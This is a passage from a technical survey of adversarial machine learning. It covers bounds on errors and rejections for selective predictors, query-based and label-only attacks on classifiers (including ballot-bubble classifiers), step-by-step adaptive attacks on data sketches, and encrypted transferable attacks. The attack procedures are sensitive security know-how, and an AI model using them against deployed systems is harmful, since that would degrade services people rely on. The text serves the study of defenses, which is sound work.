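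Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, prove the general form of this trade-off for d = 1. For any r between 0 and 1, some oblivious adversary forces at least T^r/32 expected errors or T^(1−r)/2 expected clean rejections. Blanchard and colleagues extend this result to larger d by running several trees side by side. A learner that keeps its errors on the order of T^r can then have on the order of d × T^(1−r) clean rejections. The sum of the two losses is smallest, on the order of √(dT), when they are about equal.

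Ignoring constants, for d = 1 and a million rounds, a predictor that holds its errors to about 100 makes about 10,000 clean rejections, while one that balances the two makes about 1,000 of each. The theorem that Blanchard and colleagues prove has much weaker constants and guarantees losses of at least √(dT)/1,024, or about one here, so the direct count of 430 gives a better idea of the damage.

### Learners that come close to this price

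When the source is unknown, the learner could replace the probabilities s_k with averages over past questions, but an adversary can distort these averages by repeating questions. To estimate s₁, for example, the learner could remove each past question in turn and check whether the remaining labels still determine its answer. On the line, two of 100 different questions typically fail this check, so the estimate is about 2%. If the adversary then asks one of the other 98 questions 900 more times, the estimate falls to 0.2%, although the gap hasn't changed.

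Blanchard and colleagues avoid this by counting instead of averaging, so repeating an old question can't dilute the result. They call a group of past questions shattered if, for every possible labeling of the group, some rule produces that labeling and also fits the labels of all the other past questions. Each shattered group of size k adds β^k to a new potential, where β is now small, and the empty group adds 1.

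The learner then uses the same three-quarters rule. Each error multiplies the potential by at most 3/4, and any other round multiplies it by at most 1 + β. The potential starts at 1 and can't fall below 1, so the learner can make only about one error for every 0.29/β rounds. For d = 1, a million rounds and β = 0.001, that is at most about 3,460 errors.

The bound on clean rejections again comes from reordering. An oblivious adversary's questions don't depend on the clean draws, so the clean questions could equally well have arrived in any order. Any history contains at most about 2,000 questions that the learner would have rejected if they had come last. The chance that it rejects the i-th clean question is therefore at most about 2,000/i, which adds up to about 14,500 over a million clean questions. So for the hardest classes with d = 1, the unavoidable losses over a million rounds are between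 430 and 18,000.

Summing the terms 2,000/i adds a factor of log T to the clean rejections. Blanchard and colleagues remove this factor by giving older questions more weight, so their upper and lower bounds both grow like √(dT).

Partial feedback hardly changes this result. The learner can keep all past questions without their labels, use a label only when it has made an error, and restart from the full class at regular intervals. The number of clean rejections then increases by a constant factor and a term on the order of d × log³T. In apple tasting, one-sided feedback alone could cause on the order of √T mistakes, but here the unknown source already causes that many.

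Researchers reached √(dT) in several steps. Goel and colleagues covered classes with d = 1 and axis-aligned boxes, where the answer is yes if every coordinate lies in its own range. Heinzler found a flaw in an early version of their algorithm for d = 1. On the line, after enough "no" labels, it would answer "yes" to every question in the gap, and its errors didn't reduce the quantity that was supposed to limit them, so an adversary could have kept causing errors. In the corrected version, the learner guesses in only one direction, which restores the bound.

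Edelman and Goel then covered half-planes, where a straight line separates the yes answers from the no answers. Their learner answers only when small groups of earlier questions provide so much evidence that an error would sharply reduce a running total. They point out that a learner without the option to reject can't learn half-planes reliably if an adversary may add correctly labeled examples to the training data. Such an adversary injects many examples to cause one error. This gains it little in the present model, because the learner can answer the injected questions correctly or reject them without penalty, and gets only the one question wrong.

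Yu and Blanchard gave the first guarantee for every class with finite VC dimension by combining many weak learners. The next table shows how the bounds grow when errors and clean rejections are balanced. The last column ignores constants, logarithms and the dimension.

| | Rules covered | Adversary | Growth | At a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | d = 1, boxes | adaptive | √(T log T) | 1,000 |
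| Edelman and Goel | half-planes | adaptive | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Yu and Blanchard | any finite d | oblivious | T^(3/4) | 32,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | any finite d | oblivious | √(dT) | 1,000 |

All of these guarantees assume that some rule from a known class determines every correct label. Confidence scores don't meet this assumption, because right and wrong answers can have the same score. Heinzler began to relax it by analyzing cutoffs on a line when the labels contain random errors.

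### What adaptive adversaries add

The reordering argument for general classes fails against an adaptive adversary. If the clean questions had arrived in a different order, the adversary would have injected different questions, so we can't compare the learner across orders of the same history.

Blanchard and colleagues build on a method of Yu and Blanchard to get around this. An expert whose stored examples were all clean could estimate the potential reliably. The learner has no way to identify the clean examples, so it considers an expert for every possible selection. It gives each expert a weight, halves the weight of experts that contributed to an error, and raises the weight of those that would have answered when the learner rejected. The learner then does nearly as well as the expert with the clean examples.

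This works only if the number of experts stays manageable, which requires a finite reduction dimension, D. Suppose the learner fixes the answers to a limited number of questions and keeps the rules that agree with them. Different choices leave different sets of rules, and these sets must differ in at most n^D ways on any n test questions, with n at least D. Linear classifiers, which separate yes from no with a line, a plane or the equivalent in higher dimensions, meet this condition.

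For such classes, an adaptive adversary can't make the losses grow faster than √T, apart from factors that depend on d, D and log T. Those factors are large. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, the bound on clean rejections is on the order of p⁵ × √T × log⁵T. Even in two dimensions, and ignoring constants, this bound exceeds T, the number of rounds, until T reaches roughly 10²⁰. The theorem therefore describes how the losses grow in the long run but doesn't usefully limit them in a game of a million rounds.

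Nobody has proved a general guarantee against adaptive adversaries for classes with a finite VC dimension but no finite reduction dimension. It remains open whether seeing the learner's decisions would help an adversary much for these classes. It helps very little for classes with d = 1, because Goel and colleagues' bound against adaptive adversaries is within a logarithmic factor of the number of errors an oblivious adversary can force.

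### When the learner sees every question first

An adversary that knows the training examples, the true rule and the algorithm can still do only limited damage if the learner sees all the questions before answering any. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues proved this in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). Their learner starts with n labeled examples from the clean source, then receives n unlabeled test questions at once. The adversary may have replaced any number of these questions.

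The algorithm Rejectron first finds a rule that fits the training examples. It then looks for a second rule that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test questions, and it rejects those questions. It repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

In the number-line example, an adversary might fill the test set with numbers from the gap between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in training. Rejectron's first rule puts the cutoff somewhere in that gap. Rules with the cutoff at either end of the gap fit the training examples equally well. On nearly every planted question, at least one of them disagrees with the first rule, so Rejectron rejects the question. It rejects few clean questions, because they rarely fall in the gap.

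The same reasoning works for any class with a finite VC dimension. The true rule fits the training examples, so if the first rule were wrong on many of the remaining test questions, the search would have found the true rule and rejected them. Rules that agree on many clean training examples also agree on most new clean questions, so the search rejects few clean questions.

The fraction of test questions answered wrongly and the fraction of clean questions rejected are both at most on the order of √(d/n), up to a logarithmic factor. Over n questions, this allows about √(dn) wrong answers and √(dn) rejected clean questions, the same order as when questions arrive one at a time and the two counts are balanced.

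Rejectron has two advantages over a learner in Goel and colleagues' model. Its training examples are certain to be clean, and a cluster of hostile questions is visible before it has answered any of them. A chatbot has to answer each question before it receives the next, so it can't wait for such a cluster to appear.

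## What an adversary can do without knowing the algorithm

Keeping the learning algorithm secret stops an adversary from running a copy of a deterministic learner to predict its next threshold. But a black-box adversary can still work out the rule from the decisions, use an attack that succeeds against every algorithm of a certain type, or ask questions that no learner with limited computing power answers reliably.

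### Reconstructing the rule from decisions

The number of queries an adversary needs depends on how complicated the rule is. Finding a fixed threshold on a grid of 1,000 points takes ten decisions, as shown earlier. A straight boundary in the plane takes two such searches, because two points determine a line. In d dimensions, a flat boundary takes d searches, because d points in general position determine it. With 100 dimensions and 20 decisions per search, the adversary needs 2,000 queries, and each search locates a boundary point to within about a millionth of the starting distance.

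For more complicated rules, *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) proves a lower bound on the number of queries an adversary needs. The adversary may change each input slightly. It has unlimited computing power and knows the learning algorithm, the source of the inputs and the true labels, but not the training examples or the algorithm's random bits. It succeeds if it causes at least half as many errors as it could if it knew the trained classifier exactly.

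The proof is a counting argument. An adversary that asks q yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of replies, so it ends up with one of at most 2^q plans for changing the inputs. Let s be the highest probability, over the random training examples and random bits, that any single plan succeeds. The adversary then succeeds with probability at most 2^q × s. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs

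q ≥ log₂(0.99 / s)

If s is one in a million, the adversary needs at least 20 queries. For the bound to reach 1,000 queries, s must be about 2^−1000, so training must be able to produce an enormous variety of classifiers that fail in different places.

The nearest-neighbor rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, can make errors in many places that depend on different training examples. Głuch and Urbanke place the inputs on two parallel line segments, one for each class, with training examples scattered at random along them. The classifier's errors occur in small stretches that depend only on the examples nearby, so an adversary that finds one stretch learns almost nothing about distant ones. It needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples to cause more than a certain share of the possible errors. If the learner instead fits a straight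 line to the same examples, the adversary needs only two binary searches, however many examples there are.

The nearest-neighbor bound holds even if the adversary knows the algorithm, so this classifier's protection comes from the secrecy of its training examples.

Many classifiers probably fall between these two cases. One example is a network with quadratic units that learns to separate two concentric spheres. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, which takes about 125,000 numbers to describe in 500 dimensions. Głuch and Urbanke suggest that in d dimensions the number of queries needed is between the order of d and the order of d², or 500 and 250,000 here, ignoring constants. They prove the lower bound only for a simplified model of the network.

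High accuracy also gives some protection, but not much. If every input, including the slightly changed ones, has a similarly small chance of error over the random choice of training examples, the minimum number of queries an adversary needs is roughly log₂(η / 3δ), where δ is the ordinary error rate and η is the error rate that a fully informed adversary could cause. When δ is one in a billion and η is one half, the adversary needs at least 28 queries, and each halving of δ adds only one more.

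An operator can add randomness to an existing classifier instead. Głuch and Urbanke describe a general method that at most doubles the error rate, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions grows. For a small color image of 3,072 numbers, and ignoring constants, the guarantee covers ten queries only if the adversary's changes are smaller than about 1/550 of the distance between the classes.

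### Label-only attacks in practice

Lower bounds don't show how well actual attacks perform. Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, tested attacks on classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a ballot is blank or filled. Here are four of their results for one target, an image transformer called CaiT. All four attacks saw only the predicted labels:

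| Attack | Limit on the change | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| ADBA, which estimates where the boundary lies | 16/255 per pixel | 49.4% |
| RayS, which searches for the nearest boundary | 16/255 per pixel | 49.8% |
| SurFree, which treats the boundary as flat | total length of 2 | 100% |
| Training a copy on the labels and attacking the copy | 16/255 per pixel | 100% |

An operator who had tried only SurFree or the copying attack would have thought this classifier was safe. SurFree was allowed a slightly smaller total change than ADBA and RayS, which could change all 2,000 pixels by 16/255, for a total length of about 2.8. The copying attack had the same per-pixel limit as ADBA and RayS but still failed completely.

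With only two labels, a result so close to one half could mean the attacks worked on nearly all images of one class and almost none of the other. These classifiers also have no reject option, so the figures are only indirect evidence about selective predictors.

Such attacks send many similar images, so an operator can also look for them in the query sequence. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a detector that found attack sequences with a true positive rate of up to 1.00 and a false positive rate of at most 0.06.

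### Universal attacks on sketches

A universal attack is one strategy that works against every algorithm in a class. Some of the most precise results on universal attacks concern sketches, which are small summaries of large data sets. These results don't cover selective predictors, and they don't limit how long a threshold learner can withstand an attack.

A linear sketch replaces a list of n numbers with k weighted sums of them, where k is much smaller than n. The weights form a fixed matrix that the adversary can't see. A program called the responder uses the k sums to estimate some property of the list, such as its Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squares).

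Very different lists can have the same sketch. If the sketch stores only the sum of two numbers, the lists (1, −1) and (0, 0) both give 0, although their norms are 1.41 and 0. An adversary that knew the weights could calculate such a pair without asking any questions. If the weights are random and hidden, the adversary is very unlikely to find such a pair by chance. A sketch of size k can therefore correctly answer a number of questions exponential in k, as long as the questions don't depend on earlier answers.

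Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, prove that about k² adaptive questions are enough to defeat any fixed matrix if n is more than 40k. The adversary sees only the estimates. The responder sees the current question only through the sketch, but it has unlimited computing power and knows the matrix, the attack, the whole history and the distribution of the next question. It may also change its method after every answer.

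The attack works as follows:

1. The adversary selects 40k + 1 positions in the list. It picks one at random to carry a signal, a number close to 1, and fills the others with random noise. The total size of the noise hardly varies, so the norm depends mainly on the signal.
2. It asks a batch of such questions, with a batch size proportional to k. If enough of the answers are wrong, it stops.
3. Otherwise, it adds up the noise from all the questions, with a plus sign where the responder estimated a high norm and a minus sign where it estimated a low one.
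4. It puts more noise in the direction of this sum and less in the others, and returns to step 2.

The sum is informative because the responder can't fully separate the signal from the noise. When the noise happens to look like a stronger signal in the sketch, an accurate responder is more likely to give a high estimate. Over many questions, this noise adds up in one direction. The adversary then uses more of this noise, which makes the signal harder to detect.

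A responder can try to mislead the adversary by letting its answers depend on irrelevant parts of the sketch, which adds false directions to the sum. Cohen and Stemmer's bound for such responders is only a logarithmic factor larger than their bound for responders that use just the relevant information.

With probability at least 0.9, the attack finds a batch whose error rate is within a margin of one half that the adversary chose in advance. If the responder only has to classify the norm as high or low, no attack can guarantee an error rate above one half, because a responder that flips a fair coin is wrong half the time on average.

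More accurate responders are easier to attack because their answers reveal more. For a target relative error of α, the number of questions an attack needs grows roughly like k + α²k². Ignoring constants and logarithms, a sketch with k = 10,000 fails after about 100 million questions if its answers only have to be roughly right. It fails after about a million questions if the target error is 10%, and after about 20,000 if it is 1%.

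### Why the number is about k²

An earlier attack on a different kind of sketch uses only yes-or-no answers and shows where k² comes from. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ahmadian and Cohen, 2024) studies sketches that estimate how many different elements a set contains, such as the different visitors to a website. One design assigns each possible element a random number between 0 and 1 and stores the k smallest numbers belonging to elements of the set. If k is 100 and the 100th smallest number is 0.001, the estimate is 99/0.001, or 99,000.

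The estimate depends on a few elements with very small numbers, so a set with unusually many of them looks much larger than it is, and one with unusually few looks smaller.

Ahmadian and Cohen's adversary asks threshold queries about the size of a set. The responder must answer 0 if the set has at most A elements and 1 if it has at least 2A, and either answer is acceptable in between. The adversary queries random sets and gives an element one point each time the set contains it and the answer is 1. Once an element's score is far enough above the median, the adversary adds it to a "mask", a small set that it includes in every later query. Eventually the mask contains so many of the influential elements that the sketch contains little information about the rest of the set, and no responder can answer reliably.

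On average, an influential element gains a lead of about 1/k point per question over an ordinary one. After r questions, its lead is about r/k, while chance produces differences of about √r. The lead becomes visible when r/k exceeds √r, or when r exceeds k². For k = 1,000, that takes about a million questions. This calculation ignores constants and logarithms. A responder can treat some influential elements as ordinary, but the others then gain points faster, so the total number of questions is still about k².

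The adversary can beat every responder only if it adapts its questions. If it sent them all in one batch, the responder could answer them using a small part of the sketch, and the attack would compromise only that part.

An adversary that knows the estimator can do much better. Against the standard estimators, Ahmadian and Cohen's attack needs only a number of questions proportional to k. It can fix all the questions in advance and use the answers only at the end, to build a set whose size the sketch misjudges. In tests on HyperLogLog++, a widely used estimator, 4k questions were enough to produce sets whose size it overestimated or underestimated by 40%. For k = 2,048, that is 8,192 questions, and the sketch's normal error is about 2.3%.

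Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024), in *One Attack to Rule Them All*, extend the attack to much broader classes. The next table ignores constants and logarithms:

| Sketch | Estimators covered | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common sketches for counting different elements | standard ones | k |
| The same sketches | any correct one | k² |
| Linear sketches for counting nonzero entries | any | k² |
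| Any sketch where the sketches of two sets determine the sketch of their union | any | k⁴ |
| The same, if larger sets never have less informative sketches | any | k² |
| Linear sketches for the Euclidean norm | any | k² |

The k⁴ is an upper bound on what this attack needs, and a better attack might need less.

Defenses can also reach about k² questions. A simple defense keeps k independent sketches and uses a new one for each question, so it runs out after k questions. Cohen and colleagues describe a better defense, which picks one of the k sketches at random for each question and can reuse them. It lasts for about k² questions at a fixed accuracy. Attacks succeed after roughly the same number of questions, so a cleverer estimator can't help much. To withstand 100 times as many adaptive questions, an operator needs a sketch about ten times as large.

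An operator can avoid the quadratic limit by changing the setting. Cohen and Stemmer cite a defense that restricts how often each element may appear in the questions, so that the limit applies to each element instead of to the total. They also suggest replacing the sketch periodically, which makes what the adversary has learned less useful.

A threshold learner like ExAUL draws a new threshold every round, whereas a sketch keeps the same matrix while the adversary learns about it. ExAUL's bound on the risk violation holds against every adaptive adversary for the whole game, so a universal attack can exceed it only with the small probability that the bound allows.

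However, the model that produces the answers and scores stays fixed, and it may discard information the learner would need. Cohen and Stemmer discuss an idealized version of this problem, where a predictor keeps a fixed compressed representation of its inputs and refits only the part after it. Their attack covers this case for the norm task, but they leave open when it would work against trained predictors.

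### Questions that every efficient learner gets wrong

An adversary may not need feedback if it can find questions that are difficult for every learner. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) defines a transferable attack as a way to generate questions on which every learner with limited computing power makes many errors, and which no such learner can distinguish from ordinary questions. The adversary sends these questions without seeing the learner's model or any of its earlier answers.

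The second property is what makes the attack dangerous for a selective predictor. If the predictor could recognize the questions, it would reject them.

Głuch and colleagues construct a task where such an attack exists. Each input is a point on a circle, and its label depends on which side of an unknown line through the center it lies. Half of the questions give the point unencrypted, and half give it encrypted. The encryption is fully homomorphic, which means anyone can run a program on the encrypted point and get an encrypted result, without learning the point or the result. A predictor can therefore answer an encrypted question without knowing where the point is.

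Let ε be a small error rate, say 0.001. The attack then runs as follows:

1. The adversary learns the line from about 1,000 open examples, which gives it an error rate of about 0.1%.
2. It picks a random point very close to its estimated line and encrypts it.
3. It sends this encrypted point half of the time and an ordinary open point the other half, so that the mix looks normal.

The predictor may take on the order of 1/ε² steps, or a million, while the adversary takes about a thousand. Even so, the predictor can't reduce its overall error rate much below 10ε², or one error in 100,000 questions. Those errors lie close to the true line, where the adversary's encrypted points are. The predictor therefore gets about 1% of the encrypted questions wrong, which is about 0.5% of all the adversary's questions.

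The attack therefore raises the error rate by a factor of about 500, but the predictor still answers 199 of 200 questions correctly. This error rate would hardly matter to an operator with a target risk of 10%, but would be a serious failure for one who needs fewer than one error in 10,000 answers.

A confidence score doesn't help, because the predictor couldn't compare it with a threshold. The predictor could calculate how far the encrypted point is from its boundary, but that score would also be encrypted. It could reject all the encrypted questions, but then it would also reject half of the ordinary ones.

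The construction assumes that the encryption is secure, so that no efficient program can distinguish the encryptions of any two messages. If the predictor could break the encryption, it could detect that the points were unusually close to the line. Głuch and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Any task with a transferable attack yields what cryptographers call an EFID pair, which is two sources of data that are easy to sample and very different from each other, but that no program of limited size can tell apart. Transferable attacks in this sense therefore exist only for tasks that are computationally hard in a specific way.

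Such attacks are impossible when the true rule comes from a class of bounded VC dimension, because a defense then exists against every adversary, even one with unlimited computing power. The defender inspects a whole batch of questions and either answers them with few errors or raises an alarm, and false alarms are rare. Without the encrypted half, the circle task has a VC dimension of 2, so this defense applies to it.

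Nobody has shown that ordinary trivia questions or photographs allow a transferable attack in this strict sense, though questions that fool one model often fool others. Acharya and colleagues found that ballot classifiers that withstood direct black-box attacks still misclassified images made to fool other models, but their copying attack had no effect on CaiT. The previous section's lower bound on errors when the learner doesn't know the clean source is stronger in one respect, because it needs no cryptography and applies to learners with unlimited computing power.

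### Secret randomness, query budgets and computing power

Naor and Yogev studied adaptive adversaries against Bloom filters. In this setting, we can separate what an adversary gains from secrets, from queries and from computation. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set. It always returns "yes" for a member and usually returns "no" for a non-member, but it sometimes returns a false "yes". A browser might use one to check web addresses against a list of dangerous sites.

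A simple version of the filter stores 1,000 addresses. A function assigns every possible address a number from 1 to 100,000, and the filter marks the numbers of the stored addresses. It returns "yes" if an address has a marked number. At most 1,000 numbers are marked, so a harmless address gets a wrong "yes" with probability at most 1%.

How much damage an adversary can do depends on what it knows about the function:

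- **The function is public.** An adversary that knows the stored addresses can calculate the marked numbers itself. It tries about 100 harmless addresses on its own computer for each one that has a marked number. It can then make every question produce an error, without a single test query.
- **The function is secret and completely random.** The number of a new address is independent of everything the adversary has seen. Each new harmless address therefore has at most a 1% chance of a wrong "yes", however many queries came before and however much computing power the adversary has. The adversary can still repeat an error once it has found one, so this guarantee covers only new addresses. The filter would also have to store a random number for every possible address, which defeats its purpose.
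- **A secret 128-bit key generates the function.** If no efficient program can distinguish the function from a random one, an efficient adversary does essentially no better than 1%. An adversary with unlimited computing power could test every key against the replies. Each reply about a new harmless address carries at most about 0.08 bits of information, so it would need roughly 1,600 replies to identify the key.
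- **The adversary has unlimited computing power but a limited number of queries.** The operator can use a function whose values are independent for any group of addresses up to a certain size. If that size covers the stored addresses and all the queries, the 1% bound holds again. The storage this takes grows in proportion to the number of queries.

In all four cases, the adversary may know exactly how the filter works. Only the random function or its key has to stay secret.

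A secret key doesn't protect a sketch the way it protects the filter, where replies about old addresses reveal nothing about the number of a new one. An adversary can put the same elements into many different questions to a sketch, so each answer reveals a little about elements the adversary will use again. The attacks on sketches need only those answers, so stronger encryption of the random numbers wouldn't stop them.

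### Where knowledge of the algorithm matters

The value of knowing the algorithm varies from decisive to none:

| Setting | What knowledge of the algorithm adds |
|---|---|
| Deterministic threshold learner | The adversary can predict every decision and cause a loss in every round of the two-question game |
| Sketch for counting different elements | Knowing that the estimator is a standard one reduces the number of questions from about k² to about k |
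| Fixed threshold or flat boundary | Little, because a few queries reveal the rule |
| Nearest-neighbor classifier | Not enough, because the adversary still has to find out about the training examples |
| Bloom filter with a secret key | Nothing useful to an efficient adversary without the key |
| Encrypted questions on the circle | Nothing is needed, because the attack works against every efficient learner |
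| Injected questions from an unknown source | Nothing is needed, because a fixed random strategy already forces losses that grow like √T |

An operator who publishes ExAUL's algorithm keeps its guarantee on accepted errors, although an informed adversary may get closer to the limit.

Keeping the algorithm secret also does little to prevent wrongful rejections. The adversary needs knowledge of the model, or many queries to it, to find suitable questions for the two-phase attack. After that, it can see from the accept and reject decisions when to switch phases, without knowing how the learner updates its threshold.
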